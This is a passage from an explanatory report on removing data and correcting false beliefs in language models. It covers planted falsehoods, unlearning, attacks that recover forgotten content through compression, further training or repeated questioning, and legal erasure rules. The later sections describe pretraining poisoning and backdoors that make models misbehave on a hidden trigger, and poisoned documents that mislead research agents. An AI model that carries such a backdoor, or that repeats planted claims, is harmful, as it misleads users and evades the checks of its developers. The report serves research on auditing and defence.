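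### Teaching the truth afterwards

Tian and Rizoiu tried two repairs, with the same amount of training for each: further training on text that left out the target countries, and training on true sentences about them.

When later training data left out the falsehood, the number of prompts that the model answered with a false capital still rose, from 121 to 146 out of 165 over three runs. Unlike a model retrained from scratch without the false pages, this one already had the falsehood in its weights. A developer should not expect a model to lose a falsehood just because later training data omits it.

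Training on the truth restored the direct answers. In the clearest experiment, on a 1.5-billion-weight model, false sentences had earlier replaced the true ones. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, depending on the run. In the game, however, it chose the true capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

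The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so a lingering belief in the falsehood does not seem to explain their poor decisions. Before the correction, when they still gave false capitals in answer to direct questions, they picked the right card on 81% to 94% of boards. The original damage had left their decisions largely intact, and the collapse came during the correction.

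On yes-or-no questions, the corrected models answered "true" to 50.1% of those for which "true" was right and 49.0% of those for which it was wrong, so their answers were close to random guesses. Some questions put the true and false capitals on the same side, so the right answer is the same whichever one the model believes. The corrected models got 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for corrected models with a clean history. They could complete a sentence about France's capital but could no longer use that knowledge to answer a question about it. Tian and Rizoiu did not trace the cause inside the model. Two rounds of training on short sentences of the same form, with opposite content, may have changed how the model completes those sentences and disturbed whatever it relied on to answer the other questions.

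The damage was much milder when the false sentences had been added beside true ones, which is closer to how a rumour appears on the web. Correction brought the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Some traces of the falsehood remained, as the corrected models favoured the truth by only about a third of the margin found in models that had never learned the falsehoods. When the researchers told the corrected models to use the false capital, they chose it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the models that had never learned it.

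The evidence for the severe loss therefore comes from one small model, three training runs and a rather extreme way of planting the falsehood. When the researchers repeated the correction on Llama and Gemma models, those that had never been taught the falsehood also became bad at making decisions, so the extra training caused at least part of the damage. Without such controls, a developer could easily mistake damage from the correction for a false belief that persists.

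A general exam would not have revealed any of this. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught a 9-billion-parameter model that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and all 12 of their probes about its position showed the change. Yet the model correctly answered both questions about the spleen's location in MMLU, a standard test with 14,042 questions. Its overall score fell by eight points, but truthful training on the same subject produced nearly as large a drop.

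### The number fades and the story stays

Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police said that 183 people in New South Wales had faced legal action, including cautions, and that 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts reported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 passages containing the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then prompted the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts on each of three training runs. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral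 text. Thirteen of the 15 answers were to prompts that did not mention arson.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. An auditor who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers that contained the false story.

To separate the two errors, the researchers rewrote the passages in four versions, pairing each number with each description.

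| Passages seen in training | Answers reporting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The model learned the number and the description separately, so an edit that corrected one would probably leave the other unchanged. With the true number, "arrested for arson" is a fairly small distortion of "charged over alleged deliberately lit fires". It misleads most when attached to 183. Each row's percentages come from 12 answers.

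The number also changed during training. When asked how many people had been charged, the models trained on the false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and in 3 of 48 at the end, when many said 133. The researchers compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, as someone might when deciding how seriously to take the problem. The true figure, 24, is below both. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, even as 183 became rare. The false posts did not cause all of these errors, because models trained on neutral text also drifted towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong decisions. Models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48, and none of the final models gave the right figure.

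This experiment compared models that learned different versions of a story. It did not correct a model afterwards, but it suggests that a correction would have to change both the number and the description. For the additive, the number is how many people became ill, and the description is that they became ill because they ate it. A developer who corrected only the number could leave that causal claim intact.

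### Suppressing a narrative

A distorted account may contain no single false sentence to look for, and the attitude it conveys may carry over to other topics. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when models were finetuned on liberal or conservative conversations, the shift weakened as questions moved further from the training topics, but still affected a separate task on gender bias.

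Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to remove two political narratives with existing unlearning methods. The first is that NATO expansion forced Russia into war against Ukraine, and the second is that the United States is exploiting Taiwan and will abandon it. They took both from fact-checkers and monitoring groups, which leaves open who should decide that a narrative is distorted. Their test, LENS, examines a narrative at four levels, each at a different distance from it. The last column of the table adapts these levels to the additive.

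| Level | What the prompt does | A version for the additive |
|---|---|---|
| L0, direct | Asks for an explanation of the narrative | Why does the additive damage kidneys? |
| L1, attributed | Presents the narrative as other people's view | Some parents say it damages kidneys. What is their reasoning? |
| L2, contrastive | Sets it beside a rival explanation | Does the additive cause the disease, or do kidney patients eat more of it? |
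| L3, abstract | Replaces the names with letters | People with disease B eat more of substance A. What explains this? |

They used four models with around 12 billion weights, in up to four languages. For each model and language, they collected the model's own L0 answers, and one annotator picked out those that endorsed the narrative. These answers became the forget set for NPO and three forms of gradient ascent. They gave the methods no correct account to replace the narrative.

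As unlearning went on, the models typically endorsed the narrative less, and then began to produce empty, repetitive or broken text. The most useful versions came from the middle of this process. To find them, Makovska and Fletcher used a score that rewards suppression and penalises collapse. Let B be the number of original answers that reproduce the narrative, A the number of usable answers that still do so afterwards, D the number of degraded answers afterwards, and N the total. The score is

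s · (1 − g)², where s = (B − A)/B and g = D/N.

If A is larger than B, s counts as zero. Suppose the model reproduced the narrative in 100 of 150 answers before unlearning, and we have two unlearned versions of it to compare.

| | Milder unlearning | Harsher unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductions afterwards (A) | 30 | 5 |
| Degraded answers (D) | 20 | 90 |
| Suppression (s) | 70/100 = 0.70 | 95/100 = 0.95 |
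| Degradation (g) | 20/150 = 0.133 | 90/150 = 0.60 |
| Score | 0.70 × 0.867² = 0.526 | 0.95 × 0.40² = 0.152 |

Counting reproductions alone would favour the harsher version, even though it fails to give a usable answer to three prompts out of five. The score squares the share of answers that remain usable, so at 60% degradation even perfect suppression would score only 0.16.

On the selected versions, suppression spread beyond the direct prompts used for training. For the NATO narrative, it was 74% at L0, 66% at L1 and 70% at L2. For the Taiwan narrative, it fell from 77% at L0 to 68% at L1 and 58% at L2. These averages include some complete failures. On one model, in Traditional Chinese, all four methods increased endorsement of the Taiwan narrative, from 64 of 150 answers to between 88 and 103.

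At L3, a few models filled in the missing names. Asked about the idea that a war might not have happened "if A had not expanded", one unlearned model mentioned NATO, Russia and Ukraine by itself. Makovska and Fletcher call this entity recovery. The number of answers showing it rose from 0 to 43 out of 27,720 for the NATO narrative, and from 40 to 68 for the Taiwan narrative. Those are at most a quarter of one percent of answers, so they are some evidence that the association can survive but little evidence that it often does.

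More seriously, the score does not measure whether the new answer is true. One model scored 0.95 on the Taiwan narrative in English, but when asked to compare the abandonment narrative with an explanation based on shared security interests, it said Taiwan had begun as a temporary base for the Republic of China during the Second World War, although Japan ruled the island until 1945. Another model scored a perfect 1.0, but its perplexity on text it should have kept, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from about 1.9 to 220. Some models also lost the ability to report views that differed from their own answers, so they would be no help to a parent who wants to know where the additive rumour came from. When asked to summarise the NATO argument, one replied only that Russian aggression had caused the war.

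The figures are also approximate, because a small language model labelled the answers. In a check against 381 hand-labelled answers, about a quarter of the answers the model marked as reproductions did not treat the narrative as the dominant explanation, and it missed about a quarter of the answers that did.

### What a corrected model has to do

Erasure can succeed even if the model is ignorant, wrong or easily persuaded afterward, as long as the reference model would be too. These outcomes are failures for belief correction, so it needs several standards that erasure doesn't.

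The corrected model has to give the right account, identify the rumour as a rumour, and use the right account in its decisions even when nobody raises the subject. Tests of those decisions, such as the meal plans, should use wording and tasks that did not appear in the corrective training. The best comparison is a model that had the same amount of training on the truth but never learned the rumour. Tian and Rizoiu's control models are a small working example.

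When a corrected model makes a bad decision, it may still be relying on the old falsehood, it may have picked up a new error, or it may have become worse at the task altogether. The tester has to find out which, because more training on the truth could help in the first case and make things worse in the last. The capital game and LENS both produced cases where a damaged model would have looked repaired if the tester had counted only answers that reflected the old falsehood.

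Resistance to challenge is harder to score. Slocum and colleagues gave credit to models that held on to a claim through four turns of argument, but the claims were false and the arguments against them were sound. A model that never changed its position would do very well on that test. For the additive, a fair test needs one user who repeats what a parenting forum says and another who brings a large new trial showing harm in people with a rare condition. The corrected model should keep its position with the first user and change it with the second. None of the three projects tested for both. None of them taught a large model the truth about a rumour it had picked up from ordinary web pages and then checked its decisions.

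## Who might undo the change, and how this is tested

A change that passes its tests may not last. Someone may recover the singer's address from the model, or the model may start repeating the additive rumour again. Forgetting and correction have different adversaries, who need different access and succeed in different ways.

| Goal | Adversary | Access | Succeeds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record erasure | Someone who wants to know whether a record was used | Token probabilities or weights, perhaps an older copy of the model | Detecting the record more reliably than in the reference model |
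| Record erasure | Someone who wants the record itself | Ordinary conversation | Obtaining it more often than from the reference model |
| Record erasure | Someone who tries to revive it | The weights | Recovering more of it, by further training or compression, than the reference model would yield |
| Belief correction | Someone who plants false pages | The ability to publish online | Getting a later model to assert the claim or act on it |
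| Belief correction | A persistent user | Ordinary conversation | Getting the model to abandon the truth without new evidence |
| Belief correction | Nobody | Later training on the same web | The error returns without anyone trying |

An attacker has gained nothing if they recover the singer's street no more often than a model that never saw the choir's page would guess it. Belief correction is stricter, because recovering the false belief counts as a failure even if it happens no more often than in a model that never saw the source of that belief.

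### Getting a secret back

In the mildest attack on an erased record, the attacker tries only to find out whether the developer trained on it. That alone can reveal private information. If a developer finetuned a model on letters from patients at a psychiatric clinic, anyone who can show that a particular letter was in the training data learns that its writer was a patient.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes between membership inference attacks that test whether the forget set as a group looks like unseen data and those that test a single example. Some attacks on single examples use only the unlearned model, while others compare it with the original. The comparison is a realistic threat when a developer has published the weights, because anyone may have kept the earlier version. But someone with the earlier version can already ask it for the singer's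 address, so the comparison only adds the knowledge that the developer removed her.

Membership inference suits record erasure well, since a successful erasure should leave no more sign of the record than a model retrained without it would show. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) also links the two, but argues that tests on individual examples take a lot of computation and need extra assumptions. Its alternative takes less computation but tests for statistical dependence within a group of examples, so it is poorly suited to a single web page.

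Testers often report the AUC, which here is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen forgotten example as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. If gradient ascent has made the forgotten pages so improbable that the score is 0.1, an attacker can reverse the ranking and order 90% of such pairs correctly. The target is therefore the score of a retrained model, not the lowest possible score. Yoon and colleagues note that MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning books and news, compares against a retrained model for membership inference, but treats lower scores as better when it measures whether the model repeats text or facts.

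An attacker may be able to recover removed content just by conversing with the model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) used gradient ascent, NPO and RMU to remove hazardous biology from two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The unlearned models scored about 25% on four-option questions, apart from one RMU model that scored 32%. They then told each model when its answer was wrong and asked again. Accuracy over the two rounds rose to between 54% and 72% for every model unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO.

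Much of that rise would occur by luck. A model that guesses gets 25% right, and guessing again among the other three options adds a third of the remaining 75%, for a total of 50%. Two further tests are more informative. When the researchers prevented the models from repeating their first answer, the gradient-ascent and NPO versions chose correctly among the remaining three options 51% to 68% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When the researchers only asked the models to reconsider, without saying anything was wrong, the accuracy of those versions of the 8-billion-weight model rose from about 25% to between 41% and 53%. The smaller model recovered less, and in one version hardly at all.

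Models unlearned with RMU still scored close to chance, but partly because RMU had made them unresponsive. The larger RMU model changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. Once a conversation had included hazardous biology, its score on a general exam fell from 55% to 23%. Pan and Wang found the same trade-off when they strengthened the other methods: the models recovered less knowledge but also stopped responding to corrections. The study had no retrained reference model, and its questions covered a subject rather than a list of records. It shows that knowledge remained after the models appeared to have lost it, but not which training pages it came from.

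*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many apparently forgotten answers came back after compression or repeated sampling (drawing answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one). It tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The ranges below cover the three models on direct questions.

| Method | Answers recovered by compression | Answers recovered by sampling |
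|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 78–86% | 18–83% |
| NPO | 82–87% | 30–49% |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight change that learning the material causes) | 39–66% | 16–33% |
| RMU | 18–59% | 32–74% |
| PALU (flattens the model's first predictions in an answer) | 0–51% | 4–52% |
| Attention shifting (draws attention away from forgotten words) | 0–79% | 78–96% |

A developer could undo an erasure by accident when compressing a model. Compression here means storing each weight with fewer digits, which developers routinely do to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can wipe out a small change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.514 and the compressed format keeps two decimal places, both versions become 0.51.

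The sampling results are harder to interpret because repeated attempts give a model that is only guessing more chances to be right. A fair test would sample a retrained model equally often. Qian and colleagues also used well-known facts and the Harry Potter books, which a retrained model might know from other pages. The singer's address has no other source, so the same recovery there would be much stronger evidence of failure. On the smallest model, PALU kept recovery to at most 13% of answers under any of the attacks, but it also halved the model's score on a reasoning test.

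Someone who holds the weights can train the model further. Any model will learn an address if trained on it, so this test needs a comparison. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the researchers unlearned a tenth of the data, called the forget set, and then trained the unlearned models on a random tenth of that set. They gave the same further training to a model that had never seen the forget set. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete an answer from its first few words. It stayed low throughout for the model that had never seen the forget set. NPO did best among the unlearning methods, and it stayed close to that reference when combined with the paper's new way of updating the weights.

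Other recent results are less encouraging. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training rapidly regained forgotten text. The paper's own method resisted recovery for longer but did not match retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou found that modest further training restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Some of their other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behaviour.

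*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the knowledge returns after enough further training, whichever method was used to remove it, so it is more useful to measure how quickly it returns. Recovery was strongest when the attacker had the forgotten examples, and much weaker with indirect substitutes. This limits the danger for the singer, because someone who already has the choir's page doesn't need to recover its contents from the model. The attack matters more when the forget set is large and an attacker has a few of the documents and wants the rest.

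Finally, a model's refusals can reveal what it was made to forget. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) studied methods that make a model refuse questions about what it has forgotten. Using the retained data and the model's replies, but not its weights, they identified the forgotten people or things with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. A stranger could therefore discover that the singer had wanted her address removed, without learning the address itself.

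### Getting an error back

Someone who wants the additive rumour to return can put it online and wait for the next round of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many planted documents such an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a hidden cue, or trigger.

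The attack worked with 250 documents on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

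Souly and colleagues' experiments do not show that 250 pages could make a model believe the additive rumour. Their trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the planted documents, whereas pages planted to spread a claim about a common additive would have to outweigh every page that refutes it. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

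In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a rumour. They planted opinions about rival companies in the training data, such as the claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault, then checked which company's name the model gave a higher probability in otherwise identical sentences. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, the attacker's choice got the higher probability 52.5% of the time without planted text and 63.7% of the time when planted text made up 0.001% of training tokens. After instruction training that contained none of the planted opinions, this gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3, though smaller models kept more of the effect.

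The same researchers estimated that a comment posted on a random web page would have a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. About 3.4% of pages carried comments, 72% of those comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a simulation, this removed the signal from cruder attacks such as gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted opinions intact. A rumour written in ordinary prose may therefore be harder to filter out than a backdoor.

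An attacker can undo a correction more quickly if the chatbot searches the web, because the model can pick up the false claim while answering. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents never reached the chosen false conclusions without misleading documents, but did so 54.7% of the time on average when given one. Five documents raised this only to 58.3%. The tests gave agents the documents directly, so they do not measure how often an agent would find one unaided. The results do suggest that a correction stored in the weights may not hold when the model reads the rumour again.

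A user who argues with the model has less reach, because success normally affects only one conversation. This attack needs no special skill, since models can abandon even well-established facts under pressure. It is also the only attack in the table that resembles something the model should allow, since the user may have real evidence.

The most common threat to a correction may be ordinary training. The pages that spread the rumour are still online, and a developer who trains the next model on a fresh copy of the web will collect them again. The choir's page may still be online too, but the developer can add its address to a list of pages to skip, whereas no list can cover rumour pages that people have not yet written. The developer also cannot rely on neutral text to remove the rumour, since Tian and Rizoiu found that further training without the falsehood did not remove it.

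### The asymmetry argument

These differences support an argument that erasure and correction need different standards of security. It has four premises:

1. A secret loses its protection once one attacker obtains it, so a single success can defeat erasure.
2. Any trace of the secret in the model gives attackers something to recover, so erasure should leave no more trace than the reference model would have.
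3. A false claim already in circulation is not a secret. It does harm when the model asserts it or acts on it.
4. To recognise the claim and explain why it is false, the model has to know something about it.

If all four hold, evidence that the model can still reproduce the claim counts against an erasure but not against a correction. For the additive, that ability may even be a good sign.

The first premise needs a qualification. Success defeats erasure only if it depends on the erased record, so a lucky guess does not count. The compression and relearning results support the second premise when attackers have the weights. If attackers can only chat with the model, a reliable filter might protect the singer about as well as erasure, though Pan and Wang's results suggest that making a model seem ignorant does not provide such a filter. The fourth premise seems safe for a claim that users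 are likely to bring up.

The third premise is the weakest, even for the additive. Knowing about a rumour may do a model no harm in itself but still make it easier for the model to believe the rumour again. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models adopted the false capital more readily when instructed to than models that had never learned it. A tester should therefore measure how little it takes to make a model that knows of the claim believe it again.

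### A false accusation

Suppose several websites confuse a schoolteacher with a convicted fraudster of the same name, and the model learns that the teacher was convicted of fraud. By the standard used for the additive, a good correction would leave the model able to say that the reports are false because they confuse two men.

But most people who ask about the teacher have never heard of the accusation. If a parent asks who teaches the class and the model's answer adds that he did not commit fraud, the answer introduces a suspicion. The trace is harmful here, so the third premise fails. Someone who extracts the accusation from the model obtains something damaging, much as if it were a secret.

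Erasing the accusation completely would not be enough either, because a model with no information about the mix-up has no basis for rejecting a mistaken article that a user pastes in. The teacher needs the model to leave the accusation out unless a user mentions it, and then to reject it. Refusing to discuss him at all would be a poor substitute, because a user might infer that there is something to hide.

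Tests for this case have to check for the story as well as the exact charge. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, models repeated the false arson story most often when asked for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers. Models that had read "arrested for arson" also never gave the correct description, that 24 people were "charged", while models that had read that description gave it in at least half their answers. An audit for the teacher should therefore request a staff profile or a reference, and count vague remarks about his "legal troubles" as failures.

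The case of the accusation narrows the asymmetry argument but does not refute it. A corrected model may keep its knowledge of a false claim only if that knowledge does no harm by itself, and when the claim is about a private person, it often does.

### A backdoor

A backdoor tests the other half of the third premise, that a false claim does harm only when the model asserts it or acts on it. A backdoor also does harm only when it affects what the model says or does, but the developer may not know which cue triggers it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a harmful behaviour planted in 0.1% of the initial training text persisted after later training on clean data. When the cue was present, their model, which had 4 billion weights, showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Without the cue it almost never did,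 and its scores on ordinary capability tests matched those of an unpoisoned model. In a single run with a different cue, 2,500 poisoned documents led the model to show the behaviour on 1.4% of prompts.

A model may safely know that someone planted a backdoor, and may even describe it, as long as it is no longer disposed to act on it. A tester can check the model's disposition on the additive by asking for meal plans, but ordinary requests don't reveal a backdoor, so the tester has to search for the worst case, as someone auditing a secret would.

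More clean data does not always weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where clean data made a backdoor work. The researchers finetuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt requesting a list included the name Michael. The finetuned model still answered in English. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, requested with other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

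Their explanation is that the model cannot separate the name from the task using the poisoned examples alone. From the clean examples, it learns that the task does not call for German, so it connects German with the name. The experiment shows that a developer who tests suspicious documents by training on them alone could wrongly clear them. It does not show that later clean training revives a backdoor, because the clean data was part of the same training run. Similarly, if a rumour appeared only in one community's style of writing, the model might repeat it only to users who wrote that way, though Clarke and colleagues did not test this.

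### Which audits carry over

Membership inference is a good audit for the singer example but a misleading one for the additive. In the earlier example of 1,000 false pages and 250 correct ones, the model's probability of giving the false answer equals the share of false pages, so leaving out one false page lowers it only from 80% to 79.98%. Because each page has so little effect on the claim, a membership test could find no trace of any of them while the model still gives the false answer with 80% probability. If the test does detect a page, it has probably picked up that page's particular wording.

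The test can also fail a model that has been corrected well. A model that has learned to recognise the rumour, perhaps from documents that quote it and explain the mistake, may predict the text of the rumour pages better than before. The lower loss on those pages would look like evidence that the model had trained on them and not forgotten them. A developer who tried to improve the score could remove the knowledge that lets the model warn a worried parent.

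Relearning tests can also be used for corrected beliefs, but with a different comparison. For the singer, the tester compares the erased model with one that never saw her page. For the additive, the tester would train the corrected model on a few rumour pages and check whether it returned to the false claim sooner than a model trained on the truth from the start would adopt it. Both models would probably repeat the rumour after enough false pages, so only the difference in how soon they do so is informative. Compression tests apply more directly, because rounding could cancel a small correction just as it cancels a small erasure. Qian and colleagues tested only forgetting, so it is unknown how often compression undoes corrections.

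Repeated questioning can test both goals, but the tester has to judge the answers differently. If a model that was meant to forget the singer's street names it after a user asks "are you sure?", the erasure has probably failed. A corrected model can explain the rumour in response to the same question without failing the test, as long as it doesn't endorse the rumour.

Comparing the probabilities of two answers can miss a returning error. Across three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found some models that gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one but still produced the false one in free-form answers. They found no cases of the reverse. A developer checking the additive should therefore read what the model writes, even when the probabilities favour the truth.

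## What the law requires on erasure, copyright and false statements

The law partly determines whether a developer has to pass any of these audits. Privacy law gives people some rights to have information about them erased or corrected, and copyright law lets the owner of a work stop others from copying it. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with databases, search engines and books in mind. Courts and regulators now have to decide whether the rules apply to a model's weights or only to its answers.

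### Removal, suppression and three ways of not knowing

Lawyers and engineers use "unlearning" both for removing the effect of training data from a model and for suppressing content in its outputs. Bogen and colleagues argue that neither can replace the other. An output filter would probably not satisfy a law that required removal, and a model retrained without the data may still produce outputs that a law prohibits. Neither method controls what people do with the outputs.

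Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, approach the problem through ethics and distinguish three senses of unlearning. In the strongest, the model never learns something, or forgets it exactly, as if it had never learned it. In the middle sense, it learns something and then forgets it imperfectly. In the weakest, it keeps the knowledge but does not act on it.

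Their example of the strongest sense is Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. For version 2.0, the company removed explicit images from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. Artists had also objected that the generator imitated their styles, but the company left their work in. Aslam and colleagues conclude that exact forgetting is possible and that the company chose where to apply it. The example is weaker than it looks, because Stability AI was training a new version anyway. A developer who receives a deletion request the week after a release would have to pay for a full retraining to meet that one request. The older version of Stable Diffusion also kept circulating online, and retraining could not change it.

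The middle sense covers approximate methods such as NPO. Aslam and colleagues imagine that anonymous forum users falsely accuse a man called Dorian of fraud. The posts have disappeared from the web, but a model trained on them repeats the accusation even when users ask about something else. Dorian wants the accusation removed completely, but an approximate method may leave traces of it.

Aslam and colleagues illustrate the weakest sense with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that sometimes reproduced public code almost exactly. GitHub added a filter that blocks matching outputs but did not retrain the model. Aslam and colleagues think a filter can be inadequate even if it blocks every matching output. They argue that if a government secretly recorded its citizens' movements, a promise never to use the records would not answer the complaint that it has them at all.

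They also argue that people can reasonably demand more of a developer than of a friend, because a developer can retrain a model, though this costs money. It would be unfair to insist that a friend forget every trace of an embarrassing evening, since nobody can make that happen.

This ranking suits the case of the singer but not that of the additive. In all three senses, a model either lacks a piece of information or acts as if it did, whereas a corrected model has to recognise the rumour. The closest sense is knowing the information without acting on it, which Aslam and colleagues rank lowest.

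### Personal data in the weights

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. Exceptions include freedom of expression and some research. If the singer lives in the EU and her request is valid, the developer must delete the choir's page from its stored training files. Whether it must also change the model depends on whether the model contains her personal data.

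The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, took up that question in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous just because it consists of numbers. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and someone may be able to get it out. Regulators have to decide case by case. They should treat a model as anonymous only if both of these likelihoods are insignificant:

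- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data, deliberately or by accident, by asking the model questions.

The assessment must consider every means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. For a model with published weights, these means could plausibly include the compression and further training that revived forgotten answers in experiments. For a model that people can reach only through a website, repeated questioning matters more.

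This standard differs from matching a retrained model. It concerns what people can find out, so a developer may be able to meet it by making extraction very hard, and the EDPB accepts evidence of resistance to attacks. It could also be stricter in one respect, because even a perfectly retrained model might fail it by outputting the singer's address if the address also appears on a second website that the developer still uses.

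The difference matters most when a developer trained on personal data unlawfully. Velli (2024) notes that people can then ask for erasure under Article 17 and that regulators can impose fines and other corrective measures. But according to the EDPB, if the developer later makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. A company that had trained on thousands of private letters could therefore keep any writing skill the model gained from them, whereas record erasure would require the company to give that skill up.

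Bogen and colleagues describe it as unsettled whether Article 17 covers trained models, and they think that requiring a whole model to be erased because one person asked would be an extreme reading of the article. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the article does cover trained models.

European rulings on search engines suggest an easier solution. In 2014 a Spanish man won a case that made Google remove links to outdated reports of his financial difficulties from its search results. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to delist such links on its European sites but not worldwide. Bogen and colleagues read the 2019 ruling as not necessarily requiring Google to delete the information from its storage. By analogy, it might be enough for a chatbot to reliably withhold the singer's address. The analogy is imperfect, because a search engine links to a page that somebody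 else publishes, while the developer has copied the choir's page into its own training data.

Bogen and colleagues suggest looking at why the person objects. If the singer objects because nobody asked for her consent, suppressing outputs may not resolve her complaint, and it may not matter that the model can still infer things about her from lawfully used data. If she is worried that strangers will come to her home, removal is not enough by itself. Removal and suppression can also conflict, since a filter that blocks an address has to store it.

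Someone also has to decide which data belongs to the person requesting erasure. A person who wants her photographs removed might mean only portraits, or family pictures too, or every crowd scene in which she appears. Laws tend to define deletion by user account, but web training data isn't labeled by account.

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy act to say that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting" it. The wording refers to systems, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover a model behind a reliable filter. The singer would probably gain little either way, because California's deletion right covers information that a business collected from the consumer herself, and the act excludes much publicly available information. Where the right applies, a business has 45 days to respond, extendable to 90, which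 leaves little time to retrain a large model.

United States regulators have sometimes gone much further and ordered companies to destroy models, a remedy called algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the resulting models and algorithms. Deleting a model removes every skill that came from the data, along with everything the model learned lawfully. Deletion is also easy to verify, because nobody has to measure what information remains in an altered model.

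### Song lyrics as parameters

Copyright owners have had more success than privacy campaigners in getting a court to rule on the weights themselves. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained unlawful copies of the lyrics. The judgment's title, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), refers to unlawful copying through memorisation.

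Both sides agreed that the training data had included the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, with web search turned off. For some tests, they used a version of the chatbot they had set up as an expert on lyrics. The lyrics were recognisable in the answers, and the court thought they were too long and complex for this to be chance.

OpenAI objected that a user can provoke a chatbot into saying almost anything. To show this, it offered a puzzle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six, whose answers joined together to make lines from two of the songs. The court thought the puzzle supported GEMA, because GEMA's simple questions had not steered the model that way. A model that had never seen either song could have solved the puzzle but could hardly have answered GEMA's questions.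 The puzzle therefore gave the court a rough idea of what a reference model could do, without anyone having to train one.

The court then held that lyrics spread across billions of weights count as a copy, even though nobody can point to the part that holds a particular song. German law defines a copy as any physical fixing of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards some of the original recording, and to a type of JPEG image that scatters its information through the file.

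European law has an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them for patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copying songs while preparing training data. The exception does not cover lyrics that stay in the finished model, because those copies serve no further analysis.

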